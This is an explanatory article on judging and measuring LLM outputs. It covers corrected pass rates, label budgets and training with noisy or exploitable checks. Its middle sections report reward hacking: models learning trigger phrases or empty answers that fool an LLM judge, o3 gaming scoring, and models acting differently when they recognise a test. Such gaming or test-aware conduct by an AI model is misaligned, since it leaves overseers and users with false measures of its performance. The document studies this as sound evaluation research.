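The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to 35 accuracy figures for LLM judges, and 30 of the corrected figures were above 100%. This happens whenever p is greater than 1 − r, meaning that the judge passes more outputs than its error rates would predict if every output were good. Unless the excess is small enough to be chance, the error rates must be wrong for those outputs. But wrong error rates can also give plausible answers, like the 82% for model B.

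### How many labels the correction needs

To measure a and r, someone has to label outputs by hand, and a small set of labels gives an imprecise correction. Lee and colleagues account for this with an approximate variance,

Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of judge verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people have labelled. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. After a few thousand verdicts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

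Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points when a judge with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 passes 30% of the outputs. This case is unusually easy because p equals a, so the estimate is zero and they cut off the half of the interval below zero. If half of the outputs were good, the formula above implies that a 10-point interval would require about 640 labels with the same judge, split equally between good and bad outputs. Using people alone would require about 380, so the airline would do better without the judge.

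They also work out when a judge with this correction beats human labels alone. If the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, its error rate has to be below about 15%, even in the most favourable case, when half of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

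In repeated tests on six models from Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time. They were 18 to 27 points wide, so an evaluator could tell a good model from a poor one but could not choose between two models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. The estimate is

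θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p_all − p_lab)

where ȳ is the share of the labelled outputs that people pass, p_lab is the share of those same outputs that the judge passes, and p_all is the share that the judge passes among all the outputs. The weight λ sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose the airline's staff label 200 random conversations and pass 75% of them. The judge passes 83% of those 200, but 84% of all 10,000 conversations. So the 200 were probably slightly worse than average. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes 75% + (84% − 83%) = 76%. The judge's pass rates are about 8 points too high, but subtracting one from the other cancels this error.

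A version called PPI++ chooses λ from the data. If the judge's verdicts barely correlate with the staff's, λ is near zero and the estimate is close to the staff's pass rate, so a bad judge has little effect on it. This is why the method held up better than the formula in Fiedler's biology test.

The formula works if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 works if the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate stays the same. Take Lee and colleagues' judge (a = 0.3, r = 0.1), and suppose that 75% of the airline's conversations were good in spring, when staff labelled them. The judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled at that level, so it also passed 75%. By autumn the agent had got worse and only 50% were good, but the judge passed 60%. If the airline reuses its spring labels, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives 60%. The formula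 gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50%, which is correct.

Lee and colleagues argue for the formula on these grounds, and Fiedler favours PPI++ because error rates often differ between models. Both arguments seem right. The formula suits an evaluator who has old labels and good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed. PPI++ is safer if there are fresh labels from the system under test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a third method, which builds the error rates into the estimation and can let them vary between kinds of output.

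### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any method of this kind could go. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best possible method makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time and the judge makes either kind of mistake 15% of the time. Then ρ² is about 0.33, and 200 labels do the work of about 300.

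Their main theorem is that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. In other words, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The theorem assumes that:

- human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail
- people label a random sample, without targeting particular kinds of output
- the method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average
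- the judge agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the system succeeds

Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to express the idea that the judge is no better than the system. This assumption is reasonable when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If the system fails on 10% of outputs, such a judge is wrong on at least 10% of them. The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system does, so its verdicts can't be used to estimate the failure rate very precisely.

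In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped, but the factor was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, such as when the judge can run a test or check a database. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Labelling different kinds of output separately can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely gained more than a factor of 2 for the strongest models.

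Halving the number of labels saves a lot of work when each one takes an expert an hour. The theorem also applies only to estimating a system's overall score. An airline that wants to know which of yesterday's 10,000 conversations went wrong can't find out by labelling 200 of them, but even a mediocre judge can help find them.

A small amount of correction can also help more than a lot of extra judging. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that a regression fitted to a little human-labelled data had a lower maximum error than every vote-combining method the team tried. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for finding the best few items in a list with 120 paired comparisons. A Llama judge found 50% of those items. Choosing the comparisons better raised this to only 51%, correcting for the judge's bias raised it to 61%,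 and doing both raised it to 82%, because well-chosen comparisons help only once the correction stops the method from converging on the wrong ranking.

### What a validation should report

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for anyone about to use an LLM judge:

- report κ or a similar measure alongside raw agreement
- judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias
- repeat the test at least three times, without reusing stored answers
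- use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness
- if the judge is very repeatable (above 0.95), make sure its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable

Google published similar advice in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking that a judge gives the same output the same score on repeated runs, and comparing its scores with those of human experts using chance-corrected measures. It also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and having at least two different models judge each output.

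These are sensible minimum standards, but a judge could meet them and still pick the wrong model. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of answers from models A and B above, the judge agrees with people 86% of the time and has a κ of 0.68. Its verdicts could also be perfectly repeatable. The evaluator couldn't tell from those figures that the judge accepts 10% of one model's bad answers and 40% of the other's.

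Fiedler's checklist covers this gap by having evaluators report both error rates and J, with confidence intervals, and ΔJ when they compare models. They should also say whether the scores are raw or corrected, how they collected the labels, and which sources of random variation the intervals account for. When J is low or ΔJ is large, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

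An airline choosing between two agents would take a random sample of each agent's conversations and have staff label them before seeing the judge's verdicts. If most conversations are good, the sample will contain few bad ones, and the false acceptance rate will be very uncertain. If 20 of 200 conversations are bad and the measured rate is 20%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Labelling extra conversations that the judge rejected would turn up more bad ones, but the airline would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

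### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A corrected score therefore estimates what the labellers would have said about all the outputs.

Labelling mistakes can make a good judge look inaccurate. Suppose 90% of conversations are good, the judge is always right, and staff mislabel a random 10%. Out of 1,000 conversations, staff will fail 90 of the 100 bad ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. The judge passes those 90 good conversations, so it appears to accept half of the conversations that should fail. The formula then lowers the judge's pass rate from 90%, which is correct, to 82%, which is the staff's own pass rate. Labelling mistakes can also hide a judge's errors. If a confident closing message fools both the staff and the judge,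 the judge's false acceptance rate will look much lower than it is.

Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that a judge can help correct labellers' mistakes. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably made a mistake, but others may have just given in to a fluent explanation. The researchers didn't show them an equally fluent argument for the opposite choice, so the study can't distinguish between these two reasons for changing.

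Even expert labels are hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business executives' decisions, relies on human experts because it found them the best judges of open-ended tasks. It acknowledges that other evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use no human labels in SAGE, which tests whether a judge's preferences are stable and logically consistent. For example, a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The test costs little to run and can expose a bad judge, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass easily.

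Improving the labels is usually better. Two people can label each conversation independently, and a more experienced colleague can settle disagreements. Where records exist, staff should use them instead of opinions. For refunds, a few dozen answers from the card company would also show the airline how often its labellers are wrong.

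## What happens when systems adapt to the score

Suppose the airline's staff label a sample of conversations and find that their judge passes 10% of the bad ones. They then use the judge's verdicts to train the agent. A month later the judge may pass most of the bad conversations, even though nobody has changed it.

This can happen because a false acceptance rate is an average over different kinds of bad output. If a share sₖ of the bad outputs are of kind k, and the judge passes a share aₖ of that kind, then

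a = Σ sₖaₖ

Suppose 95% of bad conversations are obvious failures, and the judge passes 5% of those failures. In the other 5% of bad conversations, the agent invents a convincing confirmation, and the judge passes them all. The false acceptance rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 10%. Training rewards the invented confirmations and discourages the obvious failures. If invented confirmations grow to 80% of bad conversations, the false acceptance rate rises to 81%.

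Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, and a system keeps trying until an answer passes. On a question it can't solve, it has an 88% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that false acceptances limit what retrying can achieve, however much computing power is available. A company that tries 50 prompts for its agent and keeps the one with the best score is also selecting partly for prompts that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

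Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the model's own majority vote served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within around 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising. In the medical-rubric experiment, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but showed no such trend with the stronger one. So error rates don't always get worse during training, and the kind of errors the check makes matters a lot.

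### Three kinds of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a fault reverses one verdict in ten. It is systematic if its probability depends on something else about the question or the response, such as its format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

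A wrong entry in an answer key causes a systematic error on one question, but a model can't use it to pass any others. A judge that passes every answer containing a certain phrase has an exploitable error, because a model can put that phrase in all its answers.

Egashira and colleagues compared these errors by training two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers to such sums without error, so they could deliberately add errors to the check used for rewards and still measure true accuracy. Before training, the models got about 20% and 16% of the sums right. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

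| Kind of error | What the check did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random | Accepted half of the wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random | Rejected half of the correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic, avoidable | Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Exploitable | Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
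| Exploitable | Accepted any answer containing a certain word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Exploitable | Accepted any answer containing a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models dealt with the format problem by switching to another format. In a more extreme test, the check rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Its accuracy still rose, but later. Systematic false rejections can therefore do little lasting harm if the model has another way to give a correct answer. But if a check rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that topic.

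### How random errors slow learning

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each response with others to the same prompt. Its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where Rᵢ is 1 if the check passes response i and 0 if it doesn't, R̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

With random errors, a correct response earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is 1 − a − r, which is Youden's J, so in a large group the average advantage of correct responses over wrong ones is

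J / σ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to work out how the share of wrong responses changes during training. If J is positive, wrong responses gradually disappear. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong responses, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Their theory implies that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not how good it eventually gets. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

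They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with five runs for each setting. The model initially solved about 12.8% of the test problems. After training, it solved 20.8% with a perfect check, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0, and only 0.16% at J = −0.1. As the theory predicts, performance improved when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The runs with imperfect checks hadn't caught up with the perfect-check run when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have.

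Training can work despite a lot of random error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left J at only 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the rewards reversed (J = 0), it didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4), so J doesn't fully predict how a model will respond. In another study in the same review, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending mainly on the model.

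### Are false acceptances worse than false rejections?

Two checks with the same J can give different results. In one of Rad and colleagues' comparisons, both checks had a J of 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when all were false acceptances. The paper attributes the difference to how quickly the last wrong responses disappear, but that part of its theory favours the check with only false acceptances, which had the lower accuracy.

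The formula J / σ gives a better explanation. At the start of training, about 87% of responses were wrong. A check that accepts every correct response and 70% of the wrong ones rewards 74% of all responses, so σ is about 0.44 and the signal is 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.7. A check that accepts 30% of the correct responses and no wrong ones rewards only 4% of all responses, so σ is about 0.19 and the signal is 0.3 / 0.19, or about 1.6. The first check gives a weaker signal because many wrong responses earn the same reward as the few correct ones.

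The real difference was probably much smaller than this, because training used groups of eight responses and the model learns nothing from a group with no rewarded response. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of groups would have no rewarded response under the second check.

The formula also implies that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances once a model gets most answers right, because there are then few wrong answers to accept and many correct ones to reject. This may be why OLMo3-7B scored lower with random false rejections (80.0%) than with random false acceptances (87.4%) in the table above, although Qwen3-1.7B showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. So random false acceptances are probably worse on hard tasks, but not always. A better reason to worry about false acceptances is that a model can learn to cause them.

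### Systematic errors that a model can't trigger

A check with a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time the question comes up, so its errors aren't random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on wrong answers and found that accuracy was 8–10% lower than with clean data. When every reference answer was wrong, training did no better than rewarding only the right format. The wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, so the model already tended to give the answers that earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

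Weak unit tests did less damage in Zhang's experiment. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 tasks from MBPP. Zhang rewarded one version using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and fixed the main predictions and the analysis in advance.

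The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained with the weak tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This small gap is fairly convincing because the final scores came from the larger test set, which should have favoured the model trained on it.

Only about half of the extra reward went to incorrect code. Of the 2,821 programs that the original tests accepted and the larger set rejected, about 48% were actually incorrect. The shares were 45% and 63% in the two other model families Zhang tested.

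The effect was probably small because the models had no general trick to learn. Each weak set of tests accepted particular wrong programs for one task, and those programs didn't help on other tasks. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewards going to such programs didn't grow during training. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might learn to exploit a weakness that many tests share.

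### How exploitable errors ruin training

In the sums experiment, exploitable errors caused either a plateau or a collapse. A plateau occurs when the model learns to trigger the error in nearly every response. The responses then all get the same reward, so the reward no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones and the model stops improving. In a collapse, the rewarded habit interferes with solving the problem. Of the two words in the table, one usually came with ordinary, mostly correct working, while the other belonged to a style of answer in which the model made up a result instead of doing the arithmetic.

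Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage,

C = (1 / |S|) Σ A*(y)

where S is the set of responses containing the trigger, the sum runs over those responses, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would have with a perfect check. C is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers tried 51 three-token phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. These four show the pattern.

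| Responses containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers led to a plateau. The third phrase was common and tended to appear in bad answers, so training reinforced those answers until the model produced almost nothing else. The fourth was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it did any harm.

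Before training, the third check would have looked good, with a J of about 0.87, because it passed every correct answer and only roughly 13% of wrong ones. The reversed rewards in Lv and colleagues' experiment had a J of only 0.2 but did far less damage. Reducing an exploitable error can even make things worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the check accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The check made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate.

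Unpredictable rewards can protect against an exploitable error. When the most harmful word earned a reward only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't learn to exploit it. This is probably because correct answers always earned the reward, so they earned more on average than the word did.

### A judge that approved empty answers

Collapse can also happen when nobody has added an error on purpose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, saw the reference answers and only had to decide whether each response matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the model's responses were the same short opening phrase with no answer after it, and the judge marked about 90% of all responses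 correct.

This judge would have passed most of the tests in the previous section. Its agreement with people on ordinary responses was κ = 0.88. But few ordinary responses are empty, so a sample of them barely tests how the judge handles empty ones. Gupta and Joshi report that responses with no content fooled the same judge 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time.

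Zhao and colleagues describe a single run, and not every run collapses. In another experiment in the survey, 5 of 10 runs with an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Anyone who reads a few responses will notice this kind of collapse. A plateau is harder to spot, because the responses still look normal and the training reward looks excellent.

Making a judge more accurate beforehand doesn't reliably prevent the problem. When Huang and colleagues trained the small LLM in their hybrid check, its recall on correct answers that the rule had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, but a model learned to fool it. That model's best version averaged 55.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 when the original LLM was used in the check.

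Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model of that size, OLMo3-32B. Most of the tasks in these studies are also mathematical, and the review found no studies that train a model using checks on long agent tasks, such as customer-service conversations.

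### Gaming by more capable models

More capable models also game checks, even outside training. They may change the test itself, for example, or find a way to produce the expected result without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an early case, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks.

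More recently, Gupta and Joshi reported that 13 leading models gamed the checks on a set of tool-use tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Differences this large could easily change a ranking, because a model that games 20% of its tasks could beat a better model that never does. Researchers at Berkeley found weaknesses that allow gaming across eight agent benchmarks they audited in April 2026.

Models can learn to game a check from examples. In one experiment in the survey, six models were first trained on solutions, only 1.2% of which gamed the check. Two of the six started gaming it within 100 steps of later training, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to game the check, but their performance levelled off instead.

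Agents that work in teams might also learn from each other to game a check. If they do, an airline that tests its agents one at a time but runs them as a team could underestimate how often they will do it.

### Contamination

A benchmark score can also rise because the tasks were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this because its tasks come from public software projects that many developers use to train their models.

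OpenAI looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to try to get the tested model to produce details that shouldn't have been in its training data. GPT-5 had access to the real solution, so an LLM judge checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much of it. All three models reproduced either the developers' own fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

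Contamination especially helps a model when the tests are flawed. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. The task is one of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which together are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

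There is strong evidence of contamination in all three models, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, and some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses. We therefore don't know how much contamination raised their scores. Knowing a library's history is also useful to a programmer who works with it, but it doesn't show that the model could fix a bug in an unfamiliar project.

Contamination can also make research on training misleading. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

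*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculation problems. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Other researchers attribute the original result to details of the training algorithm or to the model's general strength, and the question is still open. The result still casts some doubt on Lv and colleagues' 72.02%, because they tested a closely related model on the same benchmark.

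### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell that it's in a test. Suppose the airline's agent breaks the refund policy in a share v of real conversations. It recognises a share s of test conversations and always follows the policy in those. The test will then measure a violation rate of

(1 − s)v

If v is 10% and s is 80%, the measured rate is 2%. Adding more test conversations of the same kind makes this figure more precise but no closer to 10%.

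Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Models could often recognise the tests, though not as well as people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily act differently in one, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that some do. The models they studied took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test than when they weren't. This matters most for tests of whether a model follows rules, since a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems.

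### Private and fresh tasks

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to keep the tasks private. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately, as they do for its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers also grade the work. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes the way they can check the pylint test. Private tasks can also leak gradually if the evaluator sends them to a developer's servers each time it tests a model.

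Another option is to test models on fresh tasks. A program can generate unlimited new calculation problems, so the model can't have memorised them. This works best when a program can also work out the right answer, which rules out most writing and customer service tasks. Fresh tasks also need checking for errors, and if they are harder than last month's, a model's score will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

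Neither remedy stops a model from exploiting the grader. A model can learn a phrase that fools a judge and then use it on an entirely new task. It can also recognise that it is being tested on new tasks if they still look like tests. The airline could avoid this problem by using a random sample of real conversations, though staff would have to work out afterwards what the agent should have done.

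### Hardened graders

Developers can also fix the weaknesses in a grader before a model exploits them. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% without making agents worse at the tasks. Zhang found that a small audit can show which tests to fix first. The audit takes 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and compares their results on the weak tests with their results on stronger ones. The tasks it flagged were largely those on which training later rewarded wrong code (a correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions.

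Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 meaningless answers, each labelled "no", to an LLM judge's training data. The new judge almost never accepted such answers, and its agreement with people was κ = 0.90, so it hadn't simply become stricter about everything. They didn't test it as a source of rewards. In another study in the survey, a hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused in earlier runs. But when the researchers searched for new weaknesses, they found inputs that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

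Making a rule stricter can make it too narrow. Ray replaced a matcher that accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers with a stricter one that accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers in the test, but the stricter matcher could parse only 76% of responses, down from 90%. It might well have rejected some correct answers if they had been more varied.

### Occasional trusted checks

A reliable check that takes too many resources to use all the time can still help. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty check with a perfect one during training. Using the perfect check once every 10 steps mostly fixed a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that fooled the faulty check and combined it with correct working, so the faulty check still passed nearly everything and was useless for measuring progress.

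Most real tasks don't have a perfect check. If the trusted check is a stronger LLM judge, the model may learn to fool that judge too. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained with reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard.

They recommend measuring a check's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score next to the training reward. The airline could have staff label 200 random conversations from each new version of the agent, without using those labels to train the agent or choose between versions. If the judge passes 84% of conversations before training and 95% after, while staff pass 76% both times, the agent has got better at satisfying the judge but not at helping customers.

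## How automated scores compare with results in use

Labels from the airline's staff are more trustworthy than the judge's verdicts, but they are still based on transcripts. The airline cares about what happens afterwards, such as whether the money arrives and whether the customer has to call again. A few studies have compared automated scores with results like these, or with the decisions of people who would have to use or maintain the output. Most of these studies are about software, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which code to accept.

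### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and decided whether to merge each one or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

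Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that had originally solved these tasks. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than on the adjusted measure (standard error 2.7), and 34.9 points higher than on the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23% of all patches, or 33% after the adjustment. So even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly four in ten of the patches that passed. METR describes this share as "roughly half".

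The adjustment is a special case of the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate. It assumes that maintainers reject about a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, 41% of the patches from the model with a 34% acceptance rate would be good, not 50%. The baseline is also imprecise, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the same model between 42% and 62%.

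METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This could understate how many of the models' patches maintainers would accept, since some of the benchmark's tests are known to reject correct code. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this barely changed the results. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose these patches at random.

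The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards
- the patch broke other code
- the patch didn't properly fix the bug

The last two are false acceptances for anyone who wants working software. Whether poor style counts as one depends on the target quality, since someone writing a script for a single afternoon may not care about it. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch if maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores.

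There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the scores based on maintainers' decisions rose faster than test scores.

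The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. OpenAI notes that the pull requests behind such benchmarks often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the human patches were finished products. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may now be much smaller.

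An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, none was ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which the later study didn't count as a fault, and human solutions to the tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR estimated that the four patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. So a patch that isn't ready to merge can still be useful once someone has reviewed and repaired it.

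Benchmark authors can narrow the gap by writing the maintainers' standards into the criteria, as FrontierCode does. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the maintainers who wrote its criteria spent over 40 hours on each task, and that its false acceptance rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The figure is Cognition's own, and the company sells a coding agent, but the approach directly addresses the reasons METR's maintainers gave.

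### What happens after the merge

Maintainers' decisions are also imperfect evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined real fixes for slow software and found that projects merged 41% of those written by agents and 80% of those written by people. Much of this difference seems to come from people merging their own work. The share merged by someone other than the author was similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for people. Once a reviewer had approved a fix, the project merged it about 95% of the time, whether an agent or a person had written it.

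The study then measured the software's speed before and after 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so a maintainer couldn't have used them to check whether the fix worked. Timing the program is better evidence for a claim about speed than either the tests or the merge.

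Code that works well today can also make later changes harder. Researchers can measure this by asking an agent to make the same change to two versions of a project, one previously changed by an agent and the other by people. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) both use designs like this. In BOBA, which reports results for 140 projects, one model succeeded 3.6 percentage points less often when building on agent-written code (95% interval 1.1 to 6.6). For four other models, the difference was less than one point in either direction and could easily have been chance.

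This is fairly reassuring about the next change. However, that change counted as successful if it passed hidden tests, so the comparison could miss the problems with style and structure that maintainers complained about. A difference too small to detect on one request could also matter after several hundred requests.

### A doctor with a fallible assistant

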